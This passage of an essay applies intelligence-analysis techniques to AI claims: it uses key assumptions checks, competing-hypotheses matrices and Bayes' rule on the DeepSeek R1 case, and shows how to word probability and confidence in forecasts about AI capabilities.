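| GPT-6 Astra: 3% on FrontierMath Erdős | No human help; proofs in Lean | $300 per problem | No known solutions in August 2026 | Yes; a larger budget might solve more |
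| Claude Mythos Preview, early version: horizon of at least 16 hours | METR picks a scaffold on separate practice tasks | Token and time limits on each run | METR keeps its tasks private | Yes, though a rough one, with only five tasks that long |

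## Testing rival explanations of the same evidence

A high score can come from a capable model, a leaked answer key or a lenient scoring rule. Recording the test conditions can rule out some explanations but often leaves more than one. Intelligence agencies train their analysts to handle this problem with structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures meant to expose the assumptions and alternatives in an analyst's reasoning. The CIA officers who developed these techniques mostly offered them as optional aids. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, a 2004 law required US agencies to use such techniques, and they became a standard part of analysts' training.

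### The key assumptions check

An analyst writes the current judgment in one sentence, then lists every assumption that must be true for it to hold, including those so familiar that nobody mentions them. Colleagues then ask why they believe each assumption, what would make it false, and whether it was true once but may no longer be. They also work out how the judgment would change if the assumption failed. In this exercise, the CIA analysts who estimated when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb would have had to explain why they still trusted prewar surveys of Soviet uranium.

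The check also works on the example question. Suppose an analyst expects that by the end of 2027 some developer will have a model that completes half of a set of month-long projects. The analyst reasons that the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would bring the horizon to 160 hours, a working month, around June 2027.

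| Assumption | Reason for doubt | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 | Errors in the human completion times could shift it by a factor of 2.3 | Starting from 17 hours, models reach 160 hours around November 2027 |
| It keeps doubling every 3.6 months | METR's first estimate of the trend, in 2025, was about seven months | At seven months, the date moves to January 2028 |
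| Real projects are no harder than METR's tasks of the same length | Models do worse on messier tasks | If projects are as hard as METR tasks four times as long, the date moves to January 2028 |
| Some developer will pay for such long runs | Nobody outside knows the companies' plans | The answer could be no even with the ability within reach |

Even the low value for today's horizon gives a date before the deadline, so a more exact figure matters less than the pace of doubling and the realism of the tasks. A plausible error in either of those is enough to change the answer.

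### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought most analysts picked the answer they already suspected, looked for support and stopped once they had found enough. The trouble is that most evidence fits several explanations, so almost any favourite will seem well supported. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a technique that sets each piece of evidence against every rival explanation and favours the least contradicted one. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

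1. List the hypotheses, ideally with people of different backgrounds. Keep any that are merely unproven, including the possibility of deception. Heuer found more than seven hard to manage.
2. List the evidence. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well that one item fits each hypothesis.
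4. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary. Move evidence that fits all of them equally well to a separate list.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest contradictions is tentatively the most likely.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if a few critical items were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
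8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

Heuer considered the third step the most important and the easiest to get wrong. Evidence is diagnostic only if it fits some hypotheses better than others. Heuer compared weak evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. In current versions of ACH, analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings.

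### The DeepSeek surprise

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. DeepSeek reported that the final training run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. R1 scored 79.8 percent on an American mathematics exam, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, partly because investors wondered whether strong AI needed so many chips.

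Some of the surprise came from mistakenly comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure with a rival's whole budget. The figure covered only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. A key assumptions check should have exposed the mistake.

By early February, four explanations for the rest were circulating. DeepSeek might have found real efficiency gains, used more chips than it disclosed, or relied on distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model. The fourth explanation was that R1's scores overstated its ability.

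Anyone could check whether the stated training run was physically possible. For each token, training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that comes to about 330 trillion calculations a second for each chip, or a third of the H800's rated speed at standard precision. Well-run training often reaches that speed. DeepSeek supplied both the token and chip-hour figures, but they were consistent with each other.

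The hypotheses in ACH must be mutually exclusive, so each column below assumes that one explanation was enough by itself. Other reasonable ratings are possible.

| Evidence by early February 2025 | Efficiency | Undisclosed chips | Distillation | Overstated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated chip-hours fit the model's size and training data | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders who ran the public model mostly got similar scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
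| A Berkeley group made a small version of R1's training method work within days | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so rivals could not copy it directly | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
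| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−2** | **−3** | **−4** |

V3 sometimes told users it was ChatGPT, a well-known clue that the matrix leaves out. A model trained on ordinary web pages might do the same, because the web contained many of ChatGPT's answers by then, so this isn't the proof of distillation that many people took it for.

The efficiency and undisclosed-chips explanations tie for first place, but the sixth step shows that the tie depends on two pieces of evidence. Efficiency leads if SemiAnalysis's chip estimate is removed, and undisclosed chips lead if the chip-hour arithmetic is removed. An analyst in February 2025 should therefore have put most effort into checking the chip estimate and DeepSeek's figures. Leaving out OpenAI's accusation would not have broken the tie, although it received far more attention. The chip estimate was also less damning than it sounded,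 because many of the 50,000 chips were versions that Nvidia could legally sell in China when DeepSeek acquired them.

### What emerged later

R1 did a little worse on the next edition of the mathematics exam, held after its release, scoring about 70 percent. The new exam may have been harder, or R1 may have seen some of the answers to the old one. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek's newer models well behind the best American ones, especially in software engineering and hacking. R1's mathematical ability was real, but its headline scores had made DeepSeek look closer to the American companies overall than it was.

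That same month, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek said turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000. It denied deliberately training R1 on the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by those models.

The strongest accusation came a year later in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the queries. They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024, aimed partly at reasoning ability, and called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of this data.

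The advisory's list of models is hard to reconcile with its dates. It names twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1 did, and three of those, including GPT-5, were not public until August 2025 or later. The agencies were most likely counting later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating under the same names. If so, most of the list is not evidence about the surprise of January 2025, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed early enough to have been used for the original models.

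Distillation saves a lab money mainly by letting it benefit from research that a rival has already paid for. The rival's output adds little to the bill. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so even ten billion tokens would have cost only $100,000. Distillation can also work with relatively little data. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and their mathematics scores rose sharply.

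The evidence now seems to best support a mixture of real efficiency gains and distillation, while overstated scores explain the least. The evidence for efficiency gains is the firmest because DeepSeek published the model and the methods, so outsiders could examine them. Distillation very probably occurred, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of R1's performance in January 2025 came from it. A larger stock of chips probably helped with the experiments excluded from the $5.6 million figure, though it isn't needed to explain the final run.

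### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

The ACH matrix has no column for a mixture of explanations, and rewording the hypotheses does not solve the problem. If "was enough by itself" becomes "helped", OpenAI's accusation and the chip estimate no longer count against the efficiency hypothesis. Its total rises from −2 to 0, and it ranks first without any new evidence.

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence with what the analyst believed beforehand:

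P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability, how likely the hypothesis seemed before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the hypotheses' updated probabilities add up to 100 percent. Bayes' rule also needs hypotheses that exclude one another, but a combination of explanations can count as its own hypothesis.

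The example below uses two rows of the matrix, with illustrative numbers. Before seeing the evidence, the analyst gives a 60 percent chance that efficiency gains played a large part and a 40 percent chance that distillation did, and treats the two as independent. The Berkeley result has a probability of 0.8 if the efficiency gains were real and 0.3 if they weren't. OpenAI's accusation has a probability of 0.7 if distillation mattered and 0.35 if it didn't, because an embarrassed rival might well make the accusation anyway.

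| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of both items | Prior × likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and distillation | 24% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.134 | 46% |
| Efficiency only | 36% | 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 | 0.101 | 34% |
| Distillation only | 16% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.034 | 11% |
| Neither | 24% | 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 | 0.025 | 9% |

The mixture is the most likely explanation. Adding the relevant rows gives an 80 percent chance that efficiency mattered and a 57 percent chance that distillation did. If DeepSeek's reliance on distillation would have made the agencies' advisory 4.5 times as likely, the advisory raises the chance that distillation mattered from 57 percent to 86 percent. But if the agencies worked from the same logs as OpenAI, the advisory partly repeats the earlier accusation and should count for less. With a ratio of 2 instead of 4.5, the chance would rise only to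 73 percent.

ACH does not account for prior probabilities. An analyst who initially gave distillation a 10 percent chance would raise it to 18 percent after OpenAI's accusation, while one who started at 40 percent would raise it to 57 percent. Both could fill in the same matrix and get the same ranking.

ACH also ignores how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The Berkeley result scored 2 for the efficiency explanation, but the total excluded that score. ACH therefore favours vague hypotheses, because an explanation that predicts very little is hard to contradict. Before the Iraq war, a search that found nothing was consistent with both "no weapons" and "well-hidden weapons", so an analyst following the fourth step might have set it aside as uninformative. By Bayes' rule, it favours "no weapons", because a search is certain to find nothing if there are no weapons, but might find something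 if weapons are hidden.

Small differences in rating style can reverse the result too. Suppose three analysts agree that five items weakly contradict hypothesis A, for a total of −5, and that three items contradict hypothesis B more strongly. The first analyst rates all three items −2, for a total of −6, which puts A ahead. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, for −5, which is a tie. The third, who is the most cautious, rates each item −1, for −3, which puts B ahead.

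Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He called the count of minuses a rough ranking and insisted that analysts must make the decision themselves rather than defer to the matrix. He also suggested that they could fill each cell with the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. This is the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires, but the usual scoring method leaves it out.

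### Experiments with analysts

The most informative experiment on ACH involved 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. David Mandel, Mandeep Dhami and their colleagues randomly chose half to be trained in ACH and use it, while the others worked however they liked. All the analysts read about a captured man from a fictional region and judged which of four tribes he belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues such as his language and clothing. If the clues are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46, 31, 15 and 8 percent for the four tribes.

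The researchers published the analysts' probability judgments in 2018. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) then examined the analysts' written work. In the table, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and φ measures the strength of the association between two yes-or-no variables from 0 to 1.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH | Effect size |
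|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 | d = 0.43, not significant |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% | d = 0.45, not significant |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 | d = 1.59 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | φ = 0.43 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | φ = 0.03 |

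Random guesses would have had an average error of 0.33, so both groups did poorly on a task that gave them all the information they needed. The ACH group made slightly larger errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that ACH has no large benefit than that it does harm.

ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their probabilities did not improve. Untrained analysts who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such link in the ACH group. ACH's scoring rule may be the reason, since it discards much of what the analyst has learned about each clue. Critics of ACH would have predicted the neglect of population shares, because none of its steps involves setting a prior.

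In effect, the experiment compared ACH as people actually use it with the habits of fairly methodical untrained analysts. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts judged the tribes on contradictory evidence alone, as instructed, and 19 also used supporting evidence. Of the untrained analysts, 16 drew a matrix without being told to.

### Later and more realistic tests

Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that, in her test, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for a preferred answer) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

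To make the task more lifelike, Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six criminal cases, with probabilities in words such as "likely" and informants graded on the Admiralty scale. The ACH group was no more consistent than the control group on any of several tests, and its members tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. Karvetski and Mandel also mention an earlier experiment in which ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was obvious. This is a serious weakness for anyone following AI news, where many articles may repeat the same remark.

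In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in different matrix layouts. With Heuer's layout, 62 percent chose the hypothesis that looked best only if one ignored the contradictions. When the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top, 39 percent chose it (φ = 0.24 across all the layouts). Swapping the rows and columns takes no extra work, but other researchers should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

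The same paper raises the question of how much bias ACH needs to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, 66 percent weighed supporting and contradictory evidence together, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone.

ACH has also done badly at reducing assessors' bias towards the side that hired them, which matters wherever AI companies or campaign groups pay for assessments. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people trained in judging witnesses' credibility to assess a case for the defence, the accuser's side or the court. Those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined the accuser's statement than those working for the accuser's side did, and using ACH made no significant difference to this gap. However, German courts already require such experts to consider and reject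 alternative explanations, so the control group was also using part of ACH.

Some results are more favourable. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found in 2000 that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). A 2008 study of 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in novices but not in people with analytic experience, who had shown less of it to begin with. Together, the experiments suggest that ACH as a whole improves accuracy little or not at all, though some of its parts may be useful.

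### Rescaling and averaging

The experiment with UK analysts also tested two corrections that an organisation can make after the analysts have finished. The first was to adjust each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. For example, if an analyst gives 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 20 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25 percent, which is the closest set that adds up to 100.

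Rescaling cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, a 35 percent improvement (d = 0.96). Dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13. After rescaling, the difference between the ACH and control groups almost disappeared.

Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61 percent below the original figure. Most of the benefit came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts.

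These gains need some discounting because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averages avoid extreme values, and the correct answers here were not extreme. But averaging the analysts' judgments also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not, so the judgments contained some knowledge. The task had only one set of correct answers, so gains on other problems could be larger or smaller. Even so, it would take very little extra work to have three people judge the DeepSeek explanations separately, make each person's probabilities add up to 100 percent and average the results.

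### What defenders of ACH reply

Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that such techniques should be judged by the quality of the analysis rather than by accuracy, because an analyst can give a sensible probability and still see the less likely outcome happen. This is a fair objection to scoring a single forecast, but it applies less to the tribes experiment, where the researchers could calculate the right probabilities.

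The best argument for ACH is that it leaves a record. A reader of the DeepSeek matrix can see which evidence the analyst considered, dispute a single rating and check whether the conclusion changes. Readers can't do any of this with an expert's impression. The benefit depends on someone reading the matrix, and a matrix of likelihoods would be just as open as one with scores from −2 to 2.

Some evidence suggests that structured techniques widen an analyst's view. In a review for RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that agencies had strongly promoted the techniques but made little effort to evaluate them. In a pilot study of 63 intelligence products, the minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. However, analysts may have chosen the techniques for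 broader questions, and some of the products did not make their key assumptions clear. The review reached no definitive conclusion.

Defenders also say that laboratory tasks are unrealistic, because real evidence does not come with exact percentages. Critics answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. ACH also did poorly when Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence. But the researchers supplied the hypotheses in both experiments, so neither tested whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss.

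For AI claims, a written procedure may be most useful for making analysts list rival explanations. Suppose a developer announces that its model has finished a month-long software project without help. The model may have real ability, but an analyst should also consider that similar code was in the training data, that staff helped without disclosing it, or that the company ran the model fifty times and published the one success. Excitement about the announcement makes these three alternatives easy to forget. To check them, the analyst can ask the company for a test on a project written after training ended, a full log of the run, and the number of attempts, respectively.

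## Stating probability and confidence in words and numbers

After weighing rival explanations, analysts have to tell readers how likely each one is. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies finished an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow three years earlier. They wrote that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

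A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant a 20 percent chance, another 80 percent, and the rest something in between. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether its members had really agreed on the earlier ones.

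Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first gave numbers to eleven phrases, but their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five categories: "almost certain" (93 ± 6 percent), "probable" (75 ± 12 percent), "chances about even" (50 ± 10 percent), "probably not" (30 ± 10 percent) and "almost certainly not" (7 ± 5 percent). They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modified forms of it such as "serious possibility".

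Kent gave up trying to make the scale official. He called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but a lot of disagreement about other terms.

### The American and British scales

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives US agencies an official scale of seven probability bands, each with two interchangeable terms. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick".

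| US terms | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
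| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale has gaps between its bands, which presumably discourage arguments over borderline cases but leave an analyst who thinks the chance is 52 percent with no word for it. The American bands cover everything from 1 to 99 percent, but they are wide, so "unlikely" can mean one chance in five or nearly one in two. Kent would probably have disliked the British term "realistic possibility", which attaches an adjective to "possibility" as the Yugoslavia estimate did.

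The directive is an administrative order, so a future director of national intelligence could rewrite it. The 2027 intelligence bill from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence would turn most of it into law. Analysts would have to state the likelihood of an event in the directive's terms, and state their confidence in the basis for the judgment. Most products would also need a section explaining how the analysts had met the standards, although very short ones and those for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The percentages attached to the likelihood terms would stay in the directive, so a director could perhaps still change them.

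The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May, but the bill was still on the Senate's calendar in August. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version in July, and the committee's list of main measures does not include the analytic standards. Congress passed the previous year's intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2025), and this one could pass the same way. The House passed the 2027 defence bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*).

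### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood describes the event, while analytic confidence describes how well supported the judgment is. Under the directive, confidence may depend on the reasoning, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, so two agencies could use the same label for quite different evidence.

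Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how governments handle uncertainty, suggest treating confidence partly as a guide to how far new information might move a probability. Suppose two analysts both give an event a 60 percent chance. The first has studied everything available and expects next month's reports to move the figure by only a point or two. The second is waiting for a test result that will move it to either 90 or 30 percent. A decision-maker who has to act today should treat the two judgments alike, but one who can wait a month has a good reason to wait only in the second case.

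A judgment can be likely but poorly founded. An example is the judgment that some developer already has an internal model with a time horizon of more than 80 hours. If internal models are four months ahead of public ones, which have a reported horizon of 40 hours, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best internal models would be at about 86 hours. An analyst might therefore call the judgment likely, at 60 percent. But the analyst's confidence should be low, because the 40-hour figure is second-hand, and the four-month lead comes from hacking tests and could be close to zero.

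GPT-6 Astra would be unlikely to settle the next open conjecture it was given under the rules of FrontierMath Erdős. It scored 3 percent on that benchmark, based on computer-checked proofs. Because the benchmark has only 68 problems, chance could have affected the score, but the true rate is probably between about 0.4 and 10 percent. An analyst can therefore have high confidence in the judgment, as long as the new conjecture is about as hard as the old ones.

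People often confuse probability with confidence, partly because "I'm confident it will rain" ordinarily means that rain is likely. U.S. intelligence agencies have added to the confusion. Their 2002 estimate on Iraq attached confidence levels to claims without explaining what the levels meant. In January 2025 the CIA said it had "low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. A hurried reader could easily have concluded the opposite, that the CIA thought a research-related origin was unlikely.

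Likelihood and confidence also tend to go together. Strong evidence often pushes a probability towards 0 or 100 percent, while thin evidence leaves it near the analyst's starting estimate. If that estimate is already extreme, however, an analyst can judge something very likely on hardly any evidence. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The CIA's statement on COVID-19 appears to have broken this rule. The Senate bill leaves the rule out, though the directive could keep it.

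### How readers interpret the words

An official scale helps only if readers know it and use it. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities were conveyed by sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science and has its own table of probability terms. The volunteers generally gave figures closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely." Their answers also varied with their opinions about climate change. Similarly, a reader who thinks AI is mostly hype may take "likely" to mean a lower probability than a reader who is worried about AI does.

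Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart, but some disagreement remained.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019 with the American intelligence scale and 924 people recruited online. Among participants who saw only the words, an average of 32 percent of interpretations matched the directive's ranges. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", 66 percent matched. Other participants could click to open the full table, or move the mouse over a term to see its range, but neither option helped much. A glossary at the back of a report is therefore probably a poor remedy, although it is easy to add and leaves the prose unchanged. Most of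 these participants were members of the public, and officials who read intelligence every day might do better, but the members of Kent's own board were experienced and still disagreed about what such words meant.

### What rounding loses

A range in brackets still doesn't show whether the analyst meant 57 or 78 percent. In 2018, Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses, using 888,328 forecasts from a world-events tournament that the US intelligence agencies had funded. They rounded the numerical forecasts to broad categories, including the seven bands of the American scale, and scored the original and rounded versions against what happened.

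Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Rounding to seven bands reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy only slightly, but it hurt the best forecasters' accuracy more, and using fewer bands led to larger losses. Accuracy also fell for less extreme probabilities and for events more than a few days away.

Replacing a probability with a word can worsen a forecaster's score. Suppose that events a forecaster puts at 78 percent happen 78 percent of the time. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. This forecaster would score 0.172. If "likely" replaced 78 percent and were scored as the middle of its band, 67.5 percent, the score would rise by 0.105², or 0.011, to 0.183, which is about 6 percent worse. A forecaster whose 78 percent was little better than a guess would lose nothing on average,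 and might gain.

The tournament's questions were carefully worded and most resolved within a year, so its results are weaker evidence about vague questions or about AI in the 2030s. For questions like the example question, though, they give analysts a good reason to use both the word and the number, as in "likely (65 percent)."

### The case against numbers

The most common complaint about numerical probabilities is false precision. A figure of 65 percent looks like a measurement, but it may be an analyst's rough sense of a confused situation. Kent found his own eleven-step scale too fine for the evidence. Supporters of numbers reply that using a word instead hides the roughness without reducing it. Analysts can round to the nearest 5 or 10 percent and give a separate confidence level. The tournament results also suggest that good forecasters' finer distinctions are informative.

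Analysts may seem to have no basis for estimating the probability of some events. Kent wanted them to call such events simply "possible", which at least lets planners know to prepare for them. But officials still have to decide how much to spend on preparing, which requires at least an implicit probability. If the analyst doesn't give one, someone who knows less will. Giving a number with low confidence seems better than giving none, provided the reader sees both the number and the confidence level.

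Officials may also misuse numbers. In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities ranging from about 40 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound in Pakistan, and he treated the odds as roughly even. One combined figure, with an explanation of why the advisers differed, might have served him better. Words can mislead officials too. Kent noticed that readers may stop worrying about a serious event described as "improbable", even though a 30 percent chance of it deserves attention.

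Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser tested some of these fears in experiments on national security professionals, published in 2017. Contrary to critics' predictions, those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weakest estimators. Numbers therefore seem safer for readers than for untrained writers, who need regular feedback on their accuracy.

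A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief raises a more practical objection, calling the seven-band scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and saying that some of the best intelligence work happens in a quick email or phone call. The essay describes tedious debates about whether an event was likely or very likely, when the customer only needed to know it was "likely, and more than probable". The directive treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, so the essay's own example shows why a reader might want a percentage.

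Analysts may also avoid numbers for fear of blame, since nobody can easily say later that "serious possibility" was wrong. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines, but the practice did not become standard.

### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries publicly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that frontier models are "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence, in months rather than years. These statements are about capabilities, although many people took them as a forecast of attacks.

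Readers disagreed about how certain the Five Eyes agencies were. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* reports that models "could" surpass expectations, which gives no probability. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) says models are "likely to" increase cyber risk, which means a 55 to 80 percent chance on the American intelligence scale. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, wrote that models "will" transform cyber capabilities.

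News reports of the Five Eyes agencies' warning also differed on what was coming. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan (2026) wrote for CNN that models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm government and business defences were months away. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that the hacking abilities of existing frontier models would become widely available to the public within the year. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies that issued the warning, says frontier AI can already find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed.

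The wording allows all these readings. It does not define what would count as a transformation or specify whose expectations the models would exceed. "Months" could mean three or eighteen. There is no probability or confidence level, and "are anticipated" leaves out who anticipates this. Kent hoped "we anticipate" would drop out of estimates. He also complained that words like "appears" turn the writer into "everybody or nobody at all".

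The agencies may have had good reasons for this, since they wanted company leaders to repair their systems and five governments had to approve the text. But they could have published a precise judgment beside the appeal. The judgment below uses only evidence that was public by late June 2026, and its probability is illustrative.

> By 22 June 2027, a model that anyone can buy access to or download will probably (65 percent) complete the UK AI Security Institute's third cyber range, a simulated attack on a whole network. To count, the model must succeed without human help in at least half of its attempts, using only publicly available access and tools. The institute's published results will settle the question. If it publishes none, the forecast is void. Confidence in this judgment is low. The best models can already complete every step of the two earlier ranges on some attempts, and public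 models have recently trailed restricted ones by only a few months. But the best models still can't complete the third range, the institute has not shown how far they fall short, and developers' safeguards may stop public users from attempting such attacks.

A reader can now dispute the 65 percent or object that a simulated network is too easy a test, and anyone can check the result in a year. A real attack on a hospital or a ministry would need a separate judgment, because its probability would also depend on whether anyone wanted to carry it out and whether the victim reported it.

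### The example question as a judgment

The example question already has a date, but its probability depends on how fast time horizons grow and whether real projects are harder than METR's tasks of the same length, both of which the key assumptions check identified. That check used the horizons of public models. Because the question also covers internal ones, the dates below are four months earlier, in line with the rough estimate of developers' lead. The percentages are illustrative.

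| Doubling time | Difficulty of real projects | Weight | Internal model gets there | Chance of yes by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Same as METR's tasks | 37.5% | February 2027 | 95% |
| 3.6 months | Like tasks four times as long | 37.5% | September 2027 | 55% |
| 7 months | Same as METR's tasks | 12.5% | September 2027 | 55% |
| 7 months | Like tasks four times as long | 12.5% | November 2028 | 5% |

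The weights are based on a 75 percent chance that the faster pace continues and a 50 percent chance that real projects are harder. The two September dates get only 55 percent because a smaller lead would push them past the deadline. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 64 percent. Subtracting a few points seems reasonable in case no developer builds or runs a model for such long work.

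> It is likely (60 percent, illustrative) that by 31 December 2027 at least one developer will have a model that completes half or more of a set of 50 new software projects. Each project would take a skilled engineer about 160 hours. The model gets one attempt at each, with no human help and a budget no larger than the engineer's pay. Engineers who do not know who wrote the code decide whether to accept it. An outside tester's report, published by 30 June 2028, will settle the question, because the model may be internal. Confidence in this judgment is low because the estimate depends mostly on extending one trend from a starting point known only second-hand, and nobody outside the developers knows how internal models perform on projects of this length.

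The estimate depends heavily on the second assumption. An analyst who put the chance that real projects were harder at 80 percent instead of 50 percent would get 51 percent from the same table before subtracting anything. The judgment would then fall from "likely" to "roughly even chance" in the directive's terms.

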